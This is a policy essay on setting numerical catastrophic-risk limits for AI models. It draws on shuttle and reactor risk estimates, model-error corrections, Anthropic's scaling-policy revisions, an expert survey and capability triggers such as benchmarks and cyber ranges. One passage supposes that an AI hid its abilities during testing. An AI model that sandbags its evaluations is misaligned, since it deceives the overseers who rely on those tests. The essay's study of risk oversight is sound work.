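Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

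NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of losing at least two would have been 39%. If the true chance had been 1 in 100,000, that probability would have been about 1 in a million.

This comparison slightly favours the engineers, who may have raised their figures after Challenger exploded. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights after Challenger, which included one loss, Columbia in 2003. The probability of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.1% if it is 1 in 100,000. The engineers were still far closer, even though NASA had redesigned parts of the shuttle in the meantime.

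Both records are well known partly because the estimates were poor, so they probably make assessors' errors look more common than they are. But they show that estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more even in fields with good engineering data. If an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the AI model were too low by the same factor of 34 as the industry's estimate for reactors, the true figure would be 3.4 in 10,000, well over the regulator's limit.

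### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Model error is the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong, beyond the uncertainty it reports. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the assessor's argument is sound. The assessor's figure is the probability of X given A, and the regulator needs the probability of X:

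P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the assessors calculate that the AI model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong, in which case the added chance would be 1%. The total is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 10,000. This puts the model over the limit, and about 90% of the total comes from the possibility of a mistake.

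More detailed work on the same argument would not help much. Even if the assessors concluded the model added no risk, the second term alone would be 1 in 10,000. To get below that, the regulator needs better grounds for trusting the reasoning, or for thinking a mistake would be less serious.

The correction matters only for small probabilities. If the assessors had calculated 10%, a small chance of error would hardly change the total, but when the calculated figure is extremely small, the chance of error determines almost all of it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, at less than 1 in 10^40. Nobody can be that sure of having assumed the right physics, even if the figure follows from it.

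Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. A theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. A model can leave something out. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. People can also make calculation errors. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though the staff have every reason to be careful.

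Small chances of error also accumulate. In 1999, physicists calculated that an accelerator in New York had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk they reported. After the accelerator had run for five years, two other researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. The physicists had relied partly on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Correcting the flaw gave an even lower estimate of the risk.

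Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is close to zero, the true value can be much further above it than below it, though they accept that mistakes in general are as likely to make an estimate too high as too low. They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and a reported estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that the right figure was 1 in a million would still raise the overall probability to about 1 in 10 million.

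### What to assume if it is wrong

The formula is a basic rule of probability, so the main doubt is about the fallback, the probability to use if the reasoning fails. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what this should be. The table shows the regulator's total under different assumptions, again starting from a calculated 1 in 100,000.

| Chance that the reasoning is wrong | Fallback of 1 in 100 | Fallback of 1 in 1,000 | Fallback of 1 in 10,000 |
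|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.20 in 10,000 | 0.11 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10.1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.19 in 10,000 |

With a 1% chance of error, the model passes if the fallback is below about 0.9%, which is also the increase in Righetti's model for an AI that has crossed two capability thresholds without safeguards. A fallback of 1% therefore assumes that, if the assessors are wrong, the AI is about as dangerous as the AI in Righetti's scenario. This could be reasonable if the AI hid its abilities during testing, but it would be far too pessimistic if someone had rounded a number incorrectly.

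The two inputs must therefore refer to the same kind of mistake. Evidence from dosing errors and withdrawn papers shows how often people make mistakes of any kind, most of which would not turn a risk of 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 100. Multiplying that high overall rate by the consequences of the worst mistake exaggerates the total risk. A better method lists several types of mistake and gives each its own probability and fallback. For example, a 5% chance of a minor error with a fallback of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.05 in 10,000, while a 0.5% chance that the tests missed a major uplift, with a fallback of 1 in 100, adds 0.5 in 10,000. Together with the original estimate of 1 in 100,000, the total is about 0.65 in 10,000, and the model passes.

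This approach still requires guesses, but about specific failures that people can investigate. A regulator worried about hidden abilities can order different tests, whereas there is no obvious way to investigate a general worry that the reasoning is wrong.

A second assessment can sharply reduce the chance of error if it is independent. If two independent assessments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 in 10,000, which would cut the regulator's total from 1.1 to about 0.11 in 10,000. Later work on the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments in this way. Physicists first argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. Any that did not would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would already have trapped similar charged black holes made by cosmic rays (fast particles from space), and it has survived. Even if both arguments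 were wrong, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. Two assessments of an AI model that rely on the same laboratory trial or the same experts will often both be wrong, so the second adds much less protection.

Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a method on smaller and more common events. The invented event tree includes a 1 in 20 chance each year that a group attempts an attack on this scale, which implies about four attempts in 80 years. If a careful search found none, the assessors should doubt that figure, because it gives less than a 2% chance of 80 years without an attempt. This check would not test the estimate for the final step, where an attack under way kills at least 100,000 people. For that step, the regulator could follow another suggestion from Ord and colleagues and appoint one team to make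 the estimate and another to argue that the risk is higher.

### Whether there is a precise number to find

Some critics deny that a precise probability exists for such attacks. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Critics in this tradition would say that an assessor who answers "1 in 100,000" claims knowledge that nobody has.

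Imprecise probability is one way to avoid this. The assessor gives the set of values that the evidence allows, such as everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, without saying which are more likely. The regulator therefore has no weighted average to compare with the limit, as there would be with the "probability of frequency" format.

The usual reply is that the regulator has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger launch, argues that decision-makers have to use rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is also an option. A regulator who approves the AI model under the limit is acting as if the model adds a risk of less than 1 in 10,000, and it is better to state that estimate so that people can examine it.

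This is a good argument for stating a view but a weak one for giving a precise probability. A regulator who approves may put the risk at 1 in 11,000 or at 1 in a billion, and one who refuses may think the risk is probably below the limit but want a margin of safety.

The philosopher Adam Elga made a stronger argument in 2010. Suppose someone will say only that the chance of an event is between 10% and 90%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Another wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in that range, so a cautious person may refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise probability would accept at least one. One could answer that a sensible person who knew both bets would be offered would take the pair. But a regulator seldom knows which AI models will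 come next, and without numbers could easily block one model and later approve a more dangerous one.

The two views often lead to the same decision. Both support approval if the whole range is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, and both support refusal if the whole range is above it. They diverge when the limit is inside the range. If the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, an assessor who uses weights will find the model over the limit even if they give the top value a weight of only 10%. An assessor who refuses to assign weights needs some other rule, such as always using the top of the range. In both cases, the decision depends on a choice that the evidence did not settle, and the regulator should say so.

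*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI presents a harder problem than Knight's, because nobody can list all the harmful events. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. A US government programme already does something similar when it asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radiological bomb in Atlanta. In the paper's mathematical model, repeating this process gives better estimates than relying only on past events. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and the process can't reveal how many scenarios remain unimagined, but the process should at least shrink Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

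### What an assessment is good for when the total is wrong

Lewis and colleagues called event trees and fault trees a sound method and recommended that the NRC use it more, especially to compare the causes of accidents. The study they reviewed had traced the largest part of the melt risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem, which engineers had dealt with by the time of the review.

The study had also found that small leaks, human errors and fairly routine disturbances contributed much of the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, a small leak and human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had identified the kind of accident that happened next, despite its unreliable estimate of the total risk, but one accident doesn't prove the whole ranking right.

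An error that scales every cause's risk equally doesn't change how the causes rank. In Righetti's model, AI shifts most of the risk from biology PhDs to the much larger group of STEM graduates. If every yearly chance in the model were 100 times too high, that shift would still hold, but the added risk would fall from 90 times the regulator's limit to just below it.

Errors that affect some causes more than others can reverse a ranking. Suppose assessors put the chance of an attack by one route at 1 in 100,000 a year and by another at 3 in 100,000. If the first figure is 30 times too low and the second 3 times too low, the true values are 30 and 9 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues had this kind of doubt about fires and earthquakes, which the study had dismissed as negligible. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the evidence for each cause is of similar quality.

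An assessment also helps people see what they disagree about. Lewis and colleagues observed that the control-rod calculation drew the most criticism because it was so clearly defined mathematically. In more subjective disputes, each side tended just to say that the other was wrong. But readers can challenge an assumption only if they can find it, and the reviewers also called the study "inscrutable" because they had such trouble following its calculations. The NRC eventually made such assessments a major part of its work, and its guidance describes combining them with engineers' qualitative judgement.

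### How to report an estimate

The most widely read part of the *Reactor Safety Study* was its executive summary, which compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites and included too little about the uncertainty. In 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told its staff to send out copies only with the critical review. Staff who compared the study's overall risk figures with other dangers also had to mention the wide range of uncertainty and the difficulty of being confident in estimates far lower than experience can confirm.

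An assessor of an AI model can follow the same principles in four steps:

1. Give the range in the same sentence as the best estimate, and state whether it allows for mistakes in the reasoning.
2. Name the few assumptions that affect the result most, and show what happens if each is wrong.
3. Say what kind of evidence supports each step: a count of past events, an experiment, expert judgement or a guess.
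4. State in advance which findings would change the estimate, and roughly by how much.

For the regulator's case, with invented figures, the report could read:

> We estimate that the model adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. This does not include the chance that our reasoning is wrong. If we allow a 1% chance of that, with an added risk of 1 in 100 in that case, the total is 1.1 in 10,000, just over the limit. If the added risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total is 0.2 in 10,000, which is below the limit. The result depends mainly on how many skilled people would attempt an attack and on whether our tests found everything the model can do. Our figure for attempts is based on expert judgement, and our figure for laboratory help comes from one trial with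 novices. We have not run a trial with experts. If one showed that the model doubles experts' success rate, we would raise the estimate at least tenfold. If a separate team using different tests and different experts reached the same result as ours, we would lower the total to about 0.1 in 10,000.

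## Holding a company or an agency to a number

A company that could lose a product launch has a reason to write a less candid report than the one above. If the total is 1.1 in 10,000, the regulator blocks the model, and if it is 0.9 in 10,000, the company can sell it. Whether a numerical limit makes anyone more accountable therefore depends on who calculates the estimate, who can check it, and what the company loses by reporting a bad result.

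### Why distrusted institutions turn to figures

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professionals adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. Those who feel secure prefer to rely on their own judgement. In 1853, for example, leading British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could show whether a life insurance company was sound, and that only an experienced actuary could judge.

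The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, had less freedom. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and over the following decades railways, electric utilities and rival agencies challenged the Corps' calculations. The Corps responded with increasingly detailed rules for pricing benefits. Porter described quantification as a way for officials to make decisions without appearing to make them.

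AI companies and their regulators are more like the Corps than the actuaries. The companies profit from the releases whose risks they assess, and critics may accuse a regulator of favouring the industry or of restricting it too much. Porter's history explains why both might want a number, but it gives no reason to believe that number. The Corps' rules gave its opponents something to check, but the Corps still did the calculations for projects it wanted to build.

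### The case for a number, and the replies

A limit set in advance stops a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate. Suppose a company has spent heavily on a model and then estimates that it adds 3 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack. Without a limit, its managers can decide that the benefits justify the risk. If the regulator has already set the limit at 1 in 10,000, the company must withhold the model, make it safer or publicly ask for a looser limit.

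However, the company can still adjust the estimate. Suppose the model actually adds 4 in 10,000, and the estimate is the product of four inputs. If the company chooses a value 30% too low for each input, the result is 0.96 in 10,000 and the model passes. Reviewers could hardly prove any of the four values wrong, because even the middle half of an expert panel's answers can span a factor of 200. An honest company can also underestimate the risk if its analysts double-check only the results that are over the limit, because they will mostly find mistakes that raised the estimate. The regulator can reduce this problem by also fixing the method in advance, including how to choose the panel and pool its answers.

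A number also gives critics something specific to dispute. Reviewers of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, for instance, could show that its formula for repeated attacks was wrong. Verbal ratings are much harder to check. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for one group of hazards from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. Readers can't tell whether the company thinks the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold, so they can't argue that the incidents justify a bigger change. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also use words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

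But critics can challenge the assumptions only if they can see them, and most people see only the final number. A figure like 0.96 in 10,000 looks like a measurement even if two of its four inputs are guesses. Most of the documents that repeated the Lugar survey's averages left out how widely the answers varied. With biological attacks, a company also has good reason to keep some of its calculations secret, because they could help attackers. Only reviewers with access to the confidential version could then challenge those calculations.

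Numbers should also make companies easier to compare. If one company reports 0.5 in 10,000 and another reports 2 in 10,000, regulators and insurers can see which model is riskier. Now they have to compare phrases like "meaningful uplift" and "heightened risk".

The comparison is fair only if both companies calculate risk the same way. Suppose two identical models each add a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000. One company includes the earlier allowance of 1 in 10,000 for mistakes in its reasoning and reports 11 in 100,000. The other leaves it out and reports 1 in 100,000. The more candid company appears eleven times as dangerous and exceeds the limit. A common method set by an outside party would prevent this, though the permitted risks would still add up across companies.

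The last argument for a numerical limit is that it makes a value judgement public. A regulator who tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths is accepting an expected 10 deaths a year from one model. People can weigh that against the benefits or compare it with the limits for chemical works, and then demand a stricter limit, which is harder to do when the regulator promises only to keep risk "acceptable".

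But value judgements also affect the estimate. When evidence is thin, assessors have to decide how cautious to be and what to assume if they are wrong. In the earlier example of pooling three experts' answers, whether the model passed depended only on which average was used. A public debate about the limit would not cover that choice.

### What ten quiet years can show

Experience usually exposes a false estimate of a common risk. If a carmaker understates how often its brakes fail, crashes will soon show the error. But experience provides almost no check on an estimate for very rare attacks, because there are so few attacks to compare it with.

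Suppose a company reports that its model adds 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an attack. If that is true, the chance of ten years without such an added attack is 99.9%. If the real figure is 1 in 100, it is 90.4%. Ten years without one are therefore only 1.1 times as likely under the company's figure as under the higher one (a likelihood ratio of 1.1). Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, after those ten years, be 52% sure that the company was right.

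Raising the ratio to 20 would take about 300 quiet years, or about 3,300 when comparing 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 1,000. Combining companies helps a little. Ten companies over ten years provide 100 company-years, which gives a ratio of 2.7 for the first comparison, but only if each company's model would lead to its own separate attacks.

An actual attack would be much stronger evidence. An attack within ten years is about 96 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 10,000. But investigators would have to show that the model contributed to the attack, and the limit was meant to prevent it. A company that reported a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 when the true risk was 1 in 100 would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without an attack.

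In banking, by contrast, supervisors can check some self-assessed risks against outcomes. Under international rules agreed in 1996, a large bank could use its own estimate of the daily trading loss it would exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then counted how often its losses exceeded that figure. If the estimate were accurate, they would expect two or three such losses in 250 trading days, and the chance of ten or more would be below 1 in 1,000. A bank with ten or more had to hold more capital. The check works because the bank makes 250 predictions a year, but it covers only losses expected a few times a year, not the rare loss that could ruin the bank.

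### Anthropic's policy as a test case

If outcomes can't show that an estimate is false, a company that would lose a lot by crossing a limit has little reason to report crossing it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which promised stricter safeguards for models that reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic was the first AI company to adopt such a policy, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI.

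Anthropic never stated what probability of harm it would tolerate, so its policy can test the use of thresholds in general but not of numerical risk limits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2023 version contained some numbers in its rules for testing, including a sixfold safety margin between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic replaced these with more general requirements in October 2024, explaining that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

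The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The table compares the earlier policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors |
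| Protecting models from theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Required safeguards for each level | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months that assess overall risk, including from some unreleased models |

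Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its main reason for the other changes was that overall risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

Anthropic (2026) also said that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The company also cited slow government action and the difficulty of building some safeguards alone, such as the highest level of security for a model, which the research organisation RAND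 considers "currently not possible".

As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The first reason is an argument against one company binding itself alone, and it would be much weaker if a regulator bound all of them. The ambiguity would be a problem for a regulator too, and a bigger one if the limit were on risk, because the model's ability is only one of the inputs to a risk estimate.

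### Criticism, defence and later changes

Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments and other companies. The warning would be much weaker if Anthropic reported that the risk was too high but still justified the release. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

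Some people felt misled because they had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding. The promise had always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception into the clause about competitors described earlier. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was firmer than it was.

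In the company's defence, they argue that it had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last, and became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. But they note that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. The argument for openness doesn't explain why Anthropic left those out.

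They add that a company that blames a collective problem should push for laws to solve it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed principles for such laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the company's filing for its share offering, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will adopt the other measures to slow development only if the whole industry does.

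Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The most instructive changes concern the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, AI could cross this threshold by doubling the rate of progress compared with a world where AI contributed little to the research. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models effectively scale up ninefold. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one and scale up 81-fold.

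Whether progress has crossed the threshold depends on what it is compared with. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, but AI research tools kept it constant. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than the year before. In July, Anthropic specified that it would not count this as crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

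In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed the requirement to share fully unredacted reports from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the safety report for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the report's conclusion was only about that model.

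The declaration is weak evidence that companies report crossing a threshold more readily when the consequences are milder. Meeting the threshold no longer implied a pause, but Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal, and a company that sells shares faces legal penalties for misleading investors.

### What experts wanted from thresholds

Before these changes, researchers at Oxford, GovAI and the OECD surveyed specialists for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The table gives some of the average ratings.

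| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
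| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The participants cared much more about whether outsiders could verify a threshold than about whether it was a number. On the statement about quantitative thresholds, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest such share for any statement. Participants wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but were evenly divided on whether a breach should determine the decision by itself, mainly because they considered the risk estimates unreliable.

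Participants from companies were less supportive of the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Their average rating was 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. A regulator that relies on companies to report themselves should expect some resistance.

Schuett and colleagues warn that the results are suggestive rather than authoritative. Many participants came from the OECD's own network of AI experts. The survey also never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have implied that they were.

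### Which objections remain if someone else does the assessment

Having an independent assessor choose the inputs, instead of the company, would remove much of the problem with chosen inputs. But the assessor might have preferences too. The public will blame an agency that approves a model used in an attack, but will rarely notice if it blocks a safe one, so the agency may choose inputs that make models fail. An agency whose government wants a strong AI industry may choose inputs that make them pass.

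The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed also weakens if someone other than the company makes the declaration, but it remains while the company controls the evidence. The company might avoid a test that could produce an unwelcome result, or give the assessor an older version of the model. An independent assessor therefore needs the power to choose the tests and inspect the model that the company plans to release.

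An independent assessor can remove the conflict of interest, but the other objections still apply. Ten years without an attack are no better a test of an agency's estimate than of a company's. A precise total would still hide the judgements behind it unless the agency published them. The ambiguity that Anthropic described would also remain, because it comes from the state of the science, and independence doesn't supply the missing evidence.

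### What outsiders can check instead

A regulator can hold a company to claims that people can check within months, such as the assumptions behind its risk estimate. Suppose the company assumes that its safeguards stop at least 99% of attempts to obtain dangerous help. If outside testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%, which supports the assumption. If 50 succeed, the assumption is wrong. The result applies only to methods like the testers', so the regulator would have to repeat the test as attackers find new ones.

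Anthropic's roadmap contains a goal of this kind. The company promised to develop an internal method that would find at least as many serious ways around its biological and chemical filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Such a goal is much easier to test than a promise of low risk. But Anthropic set the goal, made the comparison and judged the result itself, so an outsider should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

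Companies could also make forecasts about questions that will soon have answers. Suppose a company predicts that 10% of novices will complete a laboratory task with its model, while a critic predicts 30%. If 4 of 40 novices then succeed, that result is about 100 times as likely under the company's forecast as under the critic's. A trial of 40 people can distinguish between these two forecasts far better than ten years without an attack can distinguish between an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100.

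With many such forecasts, the regulator could see whether a company tends to be too optimistic. If the company gives each of 50 unrelated setbacks a 10% chance and 15 of them happen, its probabilities are almost certainly too low. Such a poor record would be a good reason to distrust the inputs it had supplied. Accurate forecasts would not prove that its estimate for a rare attack was right, as the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggest.

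Independent recalculation is the most direct way to check whether a company has skewed its inputs in its own favor. The regulator gives a second team the same evidence but not the company's answer. If the company gets 0.9 in 10,000 and the second team gets 6 in 10,000, the regulator can find the steps where they differ and ask for better evidence on those. If the two agree, the company probably did not make an arithmetic error or skew its inputs, though both teams could still be wrong because of gaps in the evidence. Recalculation takes time and requires access to confidential material, so a regulator might reserve it for estimates within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

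Procedural duties are the easiest to verify. A regulator can require a company to run certain tests before release, keep the records, let outsiders examine them and report any safeguard that fails. An inspector does not need to know the true risk to check whether the company did these things. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of this sort, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass every year and still release a dangerous model.

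Procedures can still reveal facts that a risk figure would not show. Anthropic has to describe in its new Risk Reports any noteworthy departures from the safeguards it had said were in place. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August report disclosed an 11-month gap in the bioweapon filters and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. An outsider could not have learned of the gap from the February verdict alone. The disclosure still depended on Anthropic noticing the problem and choosing to comply, so a duty to report works better when inspectors can also examine the records.

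## Setting a capability trigger when the risk is uncertain

A company can run every required test, keep good records and still release a dangerous model if no test result obliges it to act. A trigger is a measured condition that puts a legal duty or company commitment into effect, such as a test score above which a model needs stronger safeguards. The regulator could use a capability threshold as a trigger, alongside the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year or instead of it.

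### What to measure

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and the model cannot lower that figure by deliberately doing badly on a test.

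But compute is a poor guide to capability. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice under the AI Act, assumed that the extra duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them well behind the most advanced. The threshold can also miss dangerous models. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in two years a company could match today's 10^25-operation model with only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The drafters suggested updating the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and considering measures of capability. Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test than for showing that any of them is dangerous.

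A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, measures ability more directly and is easy to repeat. It stops being useful when the best models solve nearly every task. According to Anterola and colleagues, this has happened to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises on which models now score about 93%. Scores also depend on which tasks are chosen and how the testers run the model. On CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on part of the tasks in OpenAI's own set-up, while the top score listed for the full set of 1,507 is about 20%. A trigger defined only as "50% on CyberGym" would leave room to argue about whether a model had crossed it.

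Difficulty labels can mislead too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. Both it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels did not match what was difficult for the models. A trigger based on Elite challenges would not have fired for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI places it in its highest category for cyber risk.

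Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the regulator wants to know, but they are slow and usually small. Before its trials of written plans, Anthropic decided that a twofold improvement would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.5 fell just short, with a 1.97-fold improvement, but the trials had so few participants that one or two could have changed whether it reached the threshold.

The last option is to test whether a model can complete a whole task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for hacking with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Ranges test planning and recovery from mistakes, which separate questions do not test. But AISI acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a success does not show that the same attack would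 work against a well-defended company.

A trigger based on completing the whole task would also come late. The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but neither model finished. In April, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Counting steps would have shown the trend months earlier, but it would not have distinguished the two April models, because both averaged 22 steps.

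For biological weapons, nobody can safely or legally test the whole task. Researchers can test parts of it with harmless substitutes, and someone then has to judge what success on those parts implies about the rest.

### How companies word their triggers

The table summarises wording that Anterola and colleagues collected from three companies' frameworks.

| Framework | Trigger for biology | Trigger for cyberattacks |
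|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
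| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, lower threshold (April 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | None |

OpenAI's cyber triggers describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describe how much harm it adds. A model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's if the attacks it automated did little extra damage. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the regulator cares about, but applying it requires an estimate of expected harm, which capability triggers are meant to avoid. OpenAI's biology trigger uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, so it also catches gradual increases over successive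 models.

OpenAI may soon change its wording. The company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but its November safety report on the GPT-6.2 models still used the "Critical" category.

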